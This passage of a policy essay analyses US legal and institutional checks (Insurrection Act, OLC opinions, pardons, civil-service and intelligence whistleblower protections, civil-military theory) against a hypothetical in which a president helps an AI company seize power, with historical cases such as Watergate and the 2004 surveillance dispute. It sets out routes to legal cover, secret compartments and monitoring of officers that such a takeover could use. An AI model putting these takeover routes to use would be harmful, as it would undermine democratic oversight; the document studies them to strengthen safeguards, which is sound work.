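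The Supreme Court relied on the Posse Comitatus Act when it ruled against Trump in the Chicago case in December 2025. He had called up about 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and then some from Texas, under section 12406 of Title 10, which is separate from the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president federalize the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The administration argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers such as immigration agents.

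In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military. Under that reading, a president must be unable to execute the laws even with the regular military's help. This condition can be met only where the military could lawfully execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids. Trump had not identified a law that made an exception. The ruling was preliminary, and the Court expressly left open whether judges may review a president's findings under any of these statutes.

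The Insurrection Act would supply the missing exception. Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thinks the administration's defeat could even give it "cover" for invoking the Act (*Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, 2025). Officials could say, wrongly, that the Court had left them no choice. Compared with section 12406, the Act covers the regular military as well as the Guard, has vaguer triggers and lets troops enforce the law. Croner also thinks the ruling made Trump more likely to turn to the Act next.

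So far the main restraint seems to have been political. In early 2026, Vice President Vance urged Trump to invoke the Act against protests in Minnesota, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Alaska Native News' *‘Alarm’ at White House After Vance and Miller Pushed Insurrection Act*. One aide replied that the Act was for armed rebellions, not for people blowing whistles at immigration officers. Another asked what invoking it would give them that they didn't already have and whether that was worth the bad publicity, and nobody had a good answer. A president already committed to a company's seizure of power would probably care much less about bad publicity.

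The president might not need the Insurrection Act to protect the company. Presidents have long claimed a "protective power" to guard federal people, property and functions with regular troops, and the executive branch says this is not law enforcement. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, wrote the leading opinion in 1971. Goldsmith calls the power's legal basis uncertain. A private data center isn't federal property, but if it processed federal payments, the president could say he was protecting a federal function. Panelists at Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois* thought the administration had already stretched "function" well beyond its established meaning.

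### Troops at polling places

The law is much clearer if a takeover lasts until an election. Section 592 of Title 18 makes it a crime for federal officials and officers to order or keep troops or armed men at any place where an election is being held. The penalty is up to five years in prison. The only exception is for force "necessary to repel armed enemies of the United States".

Homeland Security News Wire's *Boots Off Ballots* explains that invoking the Insurrection Act might solve a president's Posse Comitatus problem but would not override section 592, which bars federal troops from polling places except to repel armed enemies. A national emergency would most likely not satisfy that exception. The protective power doesn't help either, because polling places are not federal property. After a cyberattack, the president might call the hackers armed enemies, but the Center for American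 Progress' *Presidents Cannot Distort Laws To Justify Deploying Federal Forces* argues that the exception does not include cyberattacks.

An officer ordered to guard a polling place would therefore have a specific criminal statute to cite, unlike most officers in this scenario. But section 592 covers only places where people are voting. It wouldn't obviously stop troops from guarding a warehouse of voting machines a week later, and it would be irrelevant if the company and the president finished seizing power before any election. Finkelstein and Fissell (2026), in *What Might “Cheating” in an Election Look Like*, also consider a president who declares martial law and shuts down voting, which might not require troops at the polls.

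### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

A president can easily declare a national emergency because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define one. But a declaration gives him less power than people often suppose, because it makes available only powers that Congress has already put in other statutes. There are well over a hundred of these, and he must name the ones he is using. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

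A president could invoke two other laws in response to an attack on the power grid. Under the Federal Power Act, once the president has identified a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order utilities to take emergency measures without notice or a hearing, for up to fifteen days at a time. Under the Communications Act, a president who proclaims a threat of war can close wire communication facilities or put them under the control of a federal department. Neither law gives these powers to a company, but a department that had taken over a network could hire the company to run it. Engineers told to hand over their passwords would then be shown a presidential proclamation and a government contract.

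The Defense Production Act of 1950 would be more useful for supplying the company. It lets the president require firms to accept government orders and fill them before others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which Congress defined broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could try to use the Act to divert scarce chips or computing capacity from rivals to the favored company. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so he would need those provisions to be in force.

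A president could find legal cover in the Defense Production Act, which protects people from damages and penalties for complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A chip supplier's lawyers would probably advise it to comply with such an order and challenge it later.

None of these laws lets a president transfer Congress's powers. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even though he said the Korean War required it. But the mills were running again under government control within hours of his order, and the ruling came about eight weeks later.

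### The Office of Legal Counsel and the boat strikes

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) usually settles disagreements among executive branch lawyers about what the president may legally do. By custom, agencies treat its opinions as binding. The opinions can be secret, and the office's leaders are political appointees who work for the president whose powers they assess.

An OLC opinion also makes it unlikely that anyone who relies on it will go to prison. In 2002 the office approved brutal CIA interrogation methods, including waterboarding. Goldsmith withdrew one of the main opinions in 2004, but in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder still said that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within the legal advice. Prosecutors would have struggled to convince a jury that an interrogator should have understood the law better than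 the government's own lawyers. A soldier accused of helping the AI company could likewise argue that government lawyers had said it was legal.

The American attacks on suspected drug boats show how a president can give a military operation legal cover. On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom Trump accused of smuggling drugs. By the end of the year, similar strikes there and in the eastern Pacific had killed more than a hundred people. The administration said that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the people on the boats lawful targets. Many specialists in the law of war rejected this argument and considered the strikes unlawful killings of criminal suspects.

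OLC had written a classified opinion supporting the strikes. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that, according to the opinion, personnel who took part would not be exposed to future prosecution. NBC News reported the same month that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had warned in August that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and put service members in legal danger. More senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled him, and the strikes went ahead.

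The strikes at sea are the best recent evidence that a legal opinion can keep a disputed operation going over a military lawyer's objection, but they don't prove that the same method would work against Congress. The targets were foreigners whom the government called terrorists, and judges rarely interfere with a president's use of force abroad. At home, legislators could go to court the same day, and soldiers would recognize them. But OLC could help the company without approving the arrest of legislators. An opinion that the company's data centers performed federal functions would give legal cover to the guards there.

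### Immunity and pardons

The president himself faces little risk of prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Giving orders to the military would almost certainly count as official, but taking a bribe from the company might not.

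The ruling doesn't extend this immunity to the people who carry out his orders, so a general could go to prison for obeying an order that the president could give with impunity. A general who understood this might be more reluctant to obey.

Pardons can remove much of that reluctance. A president can pardon any federal crime, including a crime under military law, once someone has committed it, even before charges are filed. He can also pardon crimes under Washington, DC's local law, so he could pardon everyone who had stormed the Capitol on his behalf. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the January 6 attack. Those people were civilians rather than soldiers under orders, but officers deciding whether to help a later president would know about the clemency.

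A pardon can't cover future crimes, so an officer who acts before receiving one has only a promise that no court will enforce. It doesn't cover state crimes either. If soldiers seized California's governor in Sacramento, the state could charge them with kidnapping. The soldiers would reply that states can't punish federal officers for acts that were authorized by federal law and necessary and proper to their duties, and they would cite the proclamation and the OLC opinion as evidence. A pardon also doesn't prevent civil suits, although the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution.

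These protections are strongest for soldiers who act in Washington under a written legal opinion and for a president who stays in power long enough to sign the pardons. They do the least for soldiers who act in a state whose government opposes the takeover.

### Narrowing the Insurrection Act

Many people have proposed rewriting the Insurrection Act. Elizabeth Goitein and Joseph Nunn of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the congressional committee on the January 6 attack that the Act gives presidents "almost limitless discretion". *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) proposes replacing it with a law that defines the president's power more clearly and adds checks. In 2024, a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute and co-chaired by Goldsmith recommended narrower conditions for using the Act, a report to Congress within 24 hours,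 and a 30-day limit unless Congress approved more time.

Congress has not adopted these ideas. Goldsmith complained in Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* that neither Congress nor the White House showed much interest in reform during the Biden years.

The main objection is that a president needs room to act in a real emergency. In the Chicago case, Justice Kavanaugh imagined a mob outside the federal courthouse in Philadelphia threatening to attack the judges inside, with the police outnumbered and regular troops unable to arrive in time. He worried that the Court's reading of section 12406 would stop the president from federalizing the Guard even then. The governor can also be the problem, as in 1957, when the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep Black students out of school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower then used the Insurrection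 Act to protect the students from a mob. A law that required the governor's consent would have left them without that protection.

This is a good argument against requiring advance permission and against very narrow triggers, but a much weaker one against a time limit, because the courthouse crisis would be over long before 30 days had passed. At present, if the president wants a deployment to continue, Congress probably needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it by law. With an automatic time limit, he would need a majority to continue it.

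Thirty days might still be long enough for the company to take over most of the systems it wanted, and Congress couldn't vote if soldiers had locked its members out of the Capitol. The time limit would help soldiers more than it would help Congress. A captain can't easily judge whether a protest amounts to an insurrection, but he would know when 30 days had passed and could then ask his commander which law still authorized the deployment.

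## What can intelligence officers and federal agents refuse to do?

CIA analysts and FBI agents are civilians, so they can't be court-martialed for refusing an order. The worst their agency can usually do to them for disobedience alone is fire them, and they can resign instead. But the NSA also employs many service members. An NSA civilian could quit if ordered to read legislators' email for an AI company, while a sergeant given the same order would risk prison by refusing.

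But secrecy makes a civilian's refusal less effective. Intelligence officers promise to keep secrets for life, so one who resigns over an illegal surveillance program can't lawfully tell a newspaper the details, and he could get ten years in prison for revealing how the government intercepts communications. He would also need a security clearance for most comparable jobs, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals can't review the merits of an agency's decision to deny one. The NSA could also replace an officer who refused without anyone outside the agency knowing, whereas there would be witnesses if an army captain refused to clear a street.

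### The civil-service right to refuse

Most civilian federal employees have a legal protection that soldiers lack. The U.S. Code forbids agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. When Congress created this protection in 1989, it was rejecting the old policy of "obey first, grieve later", according to *Follow the Rules Act*, a 2017 House committee report. Under that policy, employees were supposed to carry out the order and then file a complaint.

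The original protection covered only refusals of orders to violate a "law". Timothy Rainey, who oversaw a State Department contract, refused to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought this would break procurement regulations, and his supervisor took the work away from him. In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that "law" meant a statute, so the protection didn't cover refusing to break a regulation. Congress extended it to rules and regulations the next year. That change could matter a great deal if a company were taking over an agency by contract, because an official told to skip the required competition might be able to cite a procurement regulation long before anyone broke a criminal law.

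An employee who refuses an order still has to be right about the law. A person who reports wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that it occurred, but the clause on refusal contains no such allowance. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, do not consider whether the employee was right until after the refusal. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, add that the Trump administration has weakened both bodies and that few employees have heard of the right to refuse. They describe Social Security staff who feared dismissal and kept giving DOGE access to records after a court had prohibited it, even though the court's order was about as clear a reason to refuse as an employee could have.

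A president can also narrow the group that has this protection. The statute excludes jobs of a "policy-determining" or "policy-advocating" character, and a February 2026 rule prepared the way for moving many career employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the administration reads these terms to cover even people who work with unpublished policy proposals. Unions have sued. OPM (2026), the government's central personnel office, promised to keep the ban on retaliation but have each agency enforce it instead of the Office of Special Counsel. *Congress can shield whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, by POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, calls protection without independent enforcement "merely symbolic".

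OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that an organization can't function if staff refuse "lawful objectives and orders", as Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports. He is right about lawful orders, and officials do sometimes disguise a policy disagreement as a legal objection. But under the new arrangement, the agency that gave an order also decides disputes about whether it was lawful.

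### What the FBI and the intelligence agencies have instead

Congress excluded the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and four other intelligence organizations from the civil-service protection. The president can also exclude other units whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but he must do so before the agency punishes the employee concerned.

Gotbaum and O'Keefe overlook this exclusion in their leading example. Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who had killed Renée Good. Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that she had another option, but the statute they rely on doesn't cover the FBI. Even if it did, she would have had to show that obeying would have required her to break the law. An agent told to drop a case against an AI company would face the same difficulty, because supervisors routinely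 close cases lawfully.

FBI agents and intelligence officers have protection when they report wrongdoing. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* covers lawful disclosures to supervisors, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, among others, but it doesn't mention refusing an order. The FBI has a similar rule.

| Employee | Protection for refusing an illegal order | Protection for reporting it | Who hears a complaint of retaliation |
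|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian employees | Yes | Yes | Office of Special Counsel or Merit Systems Protection Board |
| Schedule Policy/Career employees | Only under their agency's policy | Mainly under their agency's policy | Their own agency |
| FBI agents | No explicit protection | Yes | Justice Department, then the Merit Systems Protection Board |
| CIA and NSA civilians | No explicit protection | Yes, if the disclosure is lawful | Their inspector general, then possibly an outside panel |

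An intelligence officer could report an illegal order and then refuse it, but he would risk being fired. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, notes that whistleblower protection fails if the agency can show it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The agency could therefore say it fired the officer for disobedience, not for reporting. A bigger gap in the law is that its protections don't apply if the CIA director fires an officer under a power to dismiss people "in the interest of the United States" and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

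Even if an inspector general sides with an officer, the officer may get little, because the agency head must consider the inspector general's recommendations but needn't accept them. The officer can ask for a panel of three outside inspectors general, but *What Are My IC Protections?*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that he has no automatic right to one and that the process can take 270 days. By then, the AI company might have been running the agency's computers for months.

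Reporting to Congress is faster. An officer with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to pass a credible complaint to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on accurately, the officer can go to the committees directly, after giving notice and following the agency's security instructions.

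In 2019 this procedure stalled over a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress, and the Office of Legal Counsel backed him, arguing that the president was not a member of the intelligence community. The inspector general still told Congress that a complaint existed, which helped lead to Trump's impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. But the complaint must still concern an intelligence activity, and a lawyer for the president could argue that the president's private dealings with an AI company don't qualify.

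### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is still the basic set of rules for American intelligence agencies. It assigns their tasks and requires them to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about Americans. It generally bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the United States and bars every agency from covert action intended to influence American politics. It expressly does not authorize any violation of the Constitution or a statute.

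An NSA officer told to help the company by intercepting legislators' calls could therefore ask which approved procedure allowed it. Agency lawyers normally answer such questions, and agency heads must report suspected crimes to the attorney general and suspected violations of the executive order to an oversight board. These checks work well against a rogue officer but much less well against a president, who appoints the attorney general, the board's members and the CIA's top lawyer.

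The president can also change the order. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed that the Office of Legal Counsel thought a president could depart from an executive order without issuing a new one, because departing from it modifies or waives it. So an officer could be relying on a published rule that the president had secretly set aside. The order also lets agencies hire private companies without revealing who the customer is, so a secret contract with an AI company wouldn't by itself look suspicious.

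Inspectors general have more independence than agency lawyers because they report to Congress and can investigate without a request from agency leadership. But the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, as long as the director explains why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has also fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government.

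### J. Edgar Hoover and the Huston Plan

In June 1970 President Nixon wanted better intelligence about antiwar and Black radicals. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, worked with the intelligence agencies on a plan to open mail, expand electronic surveillance, recruit more campus informants and break into buildings. Huston told Nixon in writing that the break-ins were clearly illegal. Nixon approved the plan in July anyway.

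The heads of the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency accepted the plan, but J. Edgar Hoover, who had led the FBI since 1924, attached objections to the agencies' joint report. When Nixon's approval arrived, Hoover took the matter to Attorney General John Mitchell, who hadn't known about the plan. Hoover stopped short of refusing and wrote that the FBI would carry out the instructions if Mitchell directed it to, but would seek his authorization for the sensitive techniques case by case. Mitchell took his own objections to Nixon, who withdrew his approval within days.

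Hoover seems to have worried mostly about exposure and about other agencies intruding on the FBI's work. He was not defending civil liberties, since his agents had carried out illegal break-ins for decades. But his motives didn't change the result, and an FBI director might obstruct an AI company for equally selfish reasons, such as not wanting it to control his files. Few officials since, however, have had Hoover's reputation for being impossible to fire.

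The withdrawal also achieved less than it appeared to. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, found that the CIA had been opening Americans' mail before Nixon approved the plan and kept doing so after he withdrew it. The agencies had told Nixon in their report that this mail opening had stopped. So a president couldn't rely on the agencies to tell him which illegal activities he had approved or canceled.

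### The CIA and Watergate

The CIA helped the White House twice before it refused. In 1971 it gave Howard Hunt, a retired CIA officer working for Nixon's staff, a disguise, false identity papers and a camera. Hunt used some of this help to prepare a burglary at the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The officials who supplied the equipment hadn't been told about a burglary. An appeals court later overturned the convictions of Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez, two of the burglars Hunt recruited, because they might reasonably have believed that he had official authority.

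After the police caught burglars at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices in June 1972, the FBI began tracing their money through Mexico. On June 23 Nixon agreed that the CIA should tell the FBI to stay out of it. His aides gave this instruction to Richard Helms, the CIA's director, and his deputy, Vernon Walters. That afternoon Walters told L. Patrick Gray, the FBI's acting director, that pursuing the Mexican lead could expose CIA operations, and Gray delayed important interviews.

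Walters then checked and found no operation at risk. When the White House lawyer John Dean asked him to have the CIA pay the burglars' bail and salaries, he refused. But the agency didn't immediately correct what it had told the FBI, and on June 28 Helms still wrote that the FBI should investigate only people already arrested or under suspicion. On July 6, after Gray demanded a written request, Walters told him that the CIA had no reason to stop the investigation. Gray warned Nixon the same day that people on his staff were misusing both agencies, and the investigation went ahead.

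Nixon replaced Helms after the 1972 election. The recording of the June 23 conversation became public in August 1974, and Nixon resigned four days later.

The first request succeeded because it sounded like ordinary intelligence business, and Gray had no way to check it. The request to pay the burglars' bail was much harder to explain as intelligence work. A president who wanted the FBI to stop investigating an AI company would probably make a request like the first, for example by having an intelligence official say that the company was part of a classified operation. Gray eventually got an honest answer by insisting on a written statement, which Walters was unwilling to falsify. An intelligence chief more committed to the president might have signed a false one.

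### The surveillance dispute of March 2004

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications and collect data about Americans' calls and emails without the warrants that the surveillance statute normally required. He renewed the program about every 45 days, each time with the attorney general's signature. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel and concluded that he couldn't defend part of it, chiefly the bulk collection of data about internet communications.

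The authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital. James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to sign. On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him instead. Ashcroft also refused and told them that Comey had the authority.

Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's, and the NSA kept running it. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several other senior officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and told them to make the changes the Justice Department thought necessary. He ordered modifications a week later, and the disputed internet collection stopped that month. In July the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance let it resume on a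 different legal basis.

Threatening to resign was much more effective here than resigning quietly would have been. Bush faced an election in November and would have had to explain why the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had all left at once. A single analyst who threatened to quit would have had almost no leverage. A president might accept even senior officials' resignations if he cared more about his AI partner's success than about avoiding a scandal, or if he expected not to face another fair election.

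The refusals did not stop the NSA either. For more than a week it ran a program that the Justice Department had declined to certify as lawful. It needed a document to proceed and accepted one signed by a White House lawyer. This is the most worrying part of the episode, because a president who wants legal cover for a takeover can nearly always find a lawyer to sign something.

### Secrecy and compartments

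Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive work into compartments, so that even people with high clearances learn only what they need for their own task. This limits the damage a spy can do, but it also makes it hard for an honest officer to tell what he is helping with.

At first, so few people were involved in the surveillance program that anyone with doubts had almost nobody to ask, which made it harder to refuse. For the program's first two years, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to it, and his own boss didn't know about it. The NSA's lawyers couldn't read the opinion that supposedly made the program legal, and the agency's inspector general learned of the program only in August 2002, ten months after it began. The challenge came after Goldsmith and a few colleagues gained access and reviewed the opinions.

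A president helping an AI company seize power could put the work in a separate classified compartment. An NSA team might receive a list of phone numbers said to belong to contacts of foreign agents. An FBI squad might receive three names from that list, and the company might receive the results. If the numbers belonged to senators who planned to vote against the company, perhaps only a dozen people would know. The analysts would have no evidence that the order was illegal, so obeying it wouldn't make them cowards.

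Compartments give the few people inside them unusual power. If a program has only one qualified lawyer or a handful of engineers, a president can't easily replace them without bringing in newcomers who might also object. But he chooses whom to admit, and he would presumably choose people he trusted.

### Protecting refusal and disclosure

The simplest reform would extend the civil-service right of refusal to the FBI and the intelligence agencies. But an officer who misunderstood a secret operation could ruin it by refusing at the last minute, and the government might have to reveal secrets to prove him wrong. A panel of judges with clearances could hear such disputes in private, as judges already do with surveillance applications.

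Other proposals concern reporting. POGO's *Strengthening protections for intelligence community whistleblowers* argues that the steps for reaching Congress are too burdensome and points out that inspectors general can't force an agency to undo retaliation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends making it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress and giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine how security agencies use AI. That added capacity would help when no individual officer knows enough to complain.

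The usual objection to telling more legislators is that it leads to more leaks, which can get informants killed. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), a Drudge Retort repost of Reuters reporting, reports that Congress briefly stopped receiving some intelligence reports in June 2025 and January 2026, and that the intelligence director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

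Although the objection is a good reason not to let officers take secrets to all 535 members of Congress, it is a weak reason to obstruct disclosures to the intelligence committees, which already handle classified material. DeVine also describes the opposite risk, that officers who distrust official channels will leak instead. Edward Snowden, who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, claimed that official channels offered no protection to a contractor like him. In 2018, Congress gave intelligence contractors explicit protection against retaliation.

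The committees are useful only if their leaders want to listen. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings in the intelligence agencies, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). The same report describes little scrutiny by the Republican-run Congress over the previous two years. An officer who discovered a president's arrangement with an AI company would need either the opposing party to control a committee or someone in the president's party to take the discovery seriously.

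Congress could also require agencies to put an order in writing, with its legal basis, whenever an officer asks, and to automatically send the intelligence committees a copy if the order concerns Americans or a domestic company. The officer could ask without seeing the whole plan or being certain that it was illegal. Hoover and Gray both made progress by demanding something in writing, but each was running the FBI when he did so, and a junior analyst would need the backing of a law to make the same demand.

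## Should officers resist an elected leader at all?

An officer who gets a doubtful order in writing, with a lawyer's signature, still has to decide whether to obey it. Most scholars of civil-military relations would say the officer should obey an elected leader's order if it is a terrible mistake but refuse it if it is plainly a crime. A president who backed an AI company's seizure of power would give many orders that fit neither description.

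The study of civil-military relations grew out of a fear of armies. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called its basic problem the "civil-military problématique". According to No Left Turns' *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007), a society that fears outsiders creates an armed institution for protection and then fears that the institution will turn on the society. In the scenario considered here, the threat is the elected leader who commands the institution.

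### Huntington and Janowitz

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wanted an army that was strong enough to defend the country but too professional to threaten it. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he proposed "objective control", in which civilians choose the goals, while officers are experts in the "management of violence" and stay out of politics altogether. Huntington thought nobody could prove that a general's political judgment was better than a statesman's, so the general had to accept the statesman's as superior. *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* (Atkinson, 2015) quotes Huntington's description of an officer corps ready to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state".

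Huntington did allow exceptions. He thought professional standards justify disobedience when a statesman meddles in a purely military matter and orders something absurd, as Hitler did when he moved individual battalions around. When an order's legality is in doubt, he said, an officer should follow the courts if he can get a ruling, and otherwise study the law and decide for himself, giving considerable weight to the statesman's view. That is sensible advice, but an officer who followed it would usually obey a president who had a signed opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel.

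Atkinson, a law professor, tries to base all the exceptions on the common good, which he thinks binds civilian leaders and officers alike. But people disagree sharply about what the common good is. A president could say that the company's AI was essential to national defense and that Congress was endangering the country by obstructing it.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz agreed in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that officers should avoid party politics, but he thought many military decisions were unavoidably political. Any clash between nuclear powers could escalate, so he wanted officers to form a "constabulary force" committed to using as little force as possible. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* contrasts his view with Huntington's wish for a military somewhat isolated from society. Janowitz feared that an isolated military would drift from the society it served, and he relied on education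 and "military honor" to keep officers loyal.

Suppose the president orders troops to guard the company's data center the week Congress is due to vote on shutting it down. Huntington's kind of officer might consider the vote none of his business. Janowitz's kind would be more likely to see that the deployment could affect the vote, but he would still have to decide whether to refuse.

### The right to be wrong

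Feaver's best-known principle is that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. In *Foreign Policy: President's Wrong Is His Right* (2011), he applied it to President Obama's decision that year to bring troops home from Afghanistan. Feaver thought the timetable made no military sense and could explain it only by the next election, but he still thought Obama was within his rights. The generals had offered a range of options, including some they disliked, explained the risks, and then obeyed. If Obama turned out to be wrong, it was up to the voters to respond.

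This is a good rule for disputes over strategy, because generals are often wrong too and voters can replace a president. But the rule depends on voters having that power, and a president's right to make bad decisions can hardly include a right to prevent anyone from ever reversing them. Voters may have no way to correct a president who has locked Congress out of the Capitol and given the company control of the voter rolls.

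Feaver doesn't claim that it does. Jim Golby, an Army major and political scientist, reported in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* (2015) that Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn both think officers have a duty to resign or disobey if they receive an illegal order. This claim about professional ethics goes further than American military law, which imposes no such general duty. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver still called the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but acknowledged that it strains military professionalism.

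### Feaver's agency model

Feaver also has a theory of why officers obey in practice. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treats the civilian leader as a principal who delegates work to an agent, the military, and can't watch everything the agent does. Officers can "work" by doing what the civilians want or "shirk" by pursuing their own goals. Shirking includes foot-dragging and hostile leaks as well as open disobedience, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. Close monitoring makes shirking easier to catch, but it takes civilians time and effort.

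In its simplest form, the model predicts that an officer will shirk if

G > p × L

where G is what he gains by shirking, p is the chance that civilians detect it and punish him, and L is what the punishment would cost him.

Suppose a general privately opposes giving the company access to a personnel database. To use invented numbers, stalling is worth 20 points to him and keeping his command is worth 100. If the White House rarely checks whether such orders are carried out, he might put his chance of being caught and punished at 10%. The expected penalty is then 10 points, so he stalls. If a presidential aide starts calling every morning, the chance might rise to 50% and the expected penalty to 50 points, so he gives the company access even though he dislikes the order as much as before.

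The example suggests that a president doesn't have to convince officers that the company should have power, because he can have them watched, perhaps with the company's own software. It also shows a weakness of the model as a moral guide. By its standard of obedience, the general is shirking if he stalls, and civilian control is working perfectly if he gives the company the database, whether or not the order was lawful.

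The model is more useful for prediction, although it handles conscience poorly. An officer who would never forgive himself for firing on a crowd has an enormous G, and no realistic penalty will make him do it. But if we can choose G after seeing what he did, the model will fit any behavior. It probably works best for orders that officers dislike but don't find monstrous, and much of a gradual takeover would consist of such orders.

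An officer may also answer to both the president and Congress. According to Harnly (2021), most scholars claim that the military gets more freedom when the two want different things, since it can play one against the other. Generals who wanted to resist could therefore look to Congress for support, but Congress works slowly, and the president could relieve them of command the same day.

### When the elected leader is the danger

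In the same issue as Golby, Feaver pointed out that the United States had not seen a significant coup attempt since army officers conspired in 1783, yet nearly every secretary of defense since 1989 had taken office believing that civilians needed to take back some control from the generals. Scholars have been similarly preoccupied. Feaver's *The Right to Be Right* describes a debate between "civilian supremacists" and "professional supremacists" about how far presidents should defer to officers in wartime. Both sides assume that the president is trying to win the war and that voters can remove him if he doesn't.

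In *Breach, Neglect, Guidance*, Crosbie calls the missing case "principal breach", in which the elected leader breaks the rules. He uses a public argument from August 2020 to show how unprepared the experts were. In an open letter, retired Army officers John Nagl and Paul Yingling urged General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to order American forces to support the constitutional transfer of power if Trump refused to leave office on January 20, 2021. Golby and Kori Schake, a former Pentagon official, called this position "deeply irresponsible". James Joyner, who taught at Marine Corps University, thought the scenario was nonsensical and that Milley and his colleagues would simply refuse any manifestly illegal orders from Trump.

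Crosbie replies to Joyner that a president would obscure the line between legal and illegal orders. In each of his six coup scenarios, he thought the hardest thing would be identifying when officers should stop obeying. A president might also exploit officers' sincere wish to stay out of politics, and count on them to do nothing while armed supporters took control. If soldiers may act only on the instructions of a lawful civilian superior, they can't do much about a superior who has broken the law. Courts, governors and Congress can still act, so Crosbie goes a little too far in suggesting that such a dispute is then impossible to resolve, but they may need somebody with weapons to enforce their decisions.

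"Obey the civilians" is also ambiguous when civilians are fighting each other. In a passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Something Nice about Sam Huntington*, Huntington himself compares civilian control to "states' rights", a slogan that groups use when it helps them against other groups. If the president orders troops into the Capitol and Congress orders them out, both orders come from elected civilians, so the officer can't decide which to obey by appealing to civilian control.

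In a broader criticism, Rosa Brooks argues that armed units no longer have a near-monopoly on large-scale coercion. The framers of the Constitution divided authority over the military because armed units had that near-monopoly then, and most later scholars also assumed that the military was the main institution able to subvert democracy by force. But in 2021 criminals used ransomware to shut down plants that produced a fifth of American meat, and Elon Musk can deny armies the satellite internet service they depend on. AI-generated fakes might disrupt an election more cheaply than soldiers could. Brooks counts DOGE's takeover of agencies' computers as another example.

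Even if she is right, armed force could still decide the outcome. If a judge ordered the company out of a government building and its staff stayed, marshals or soldiers would have to remove them. The company's power over computers might make troops unnecessary for months, but then what one group of them did on a particular day could matter a great deal.

### The weaknesses of neutrality

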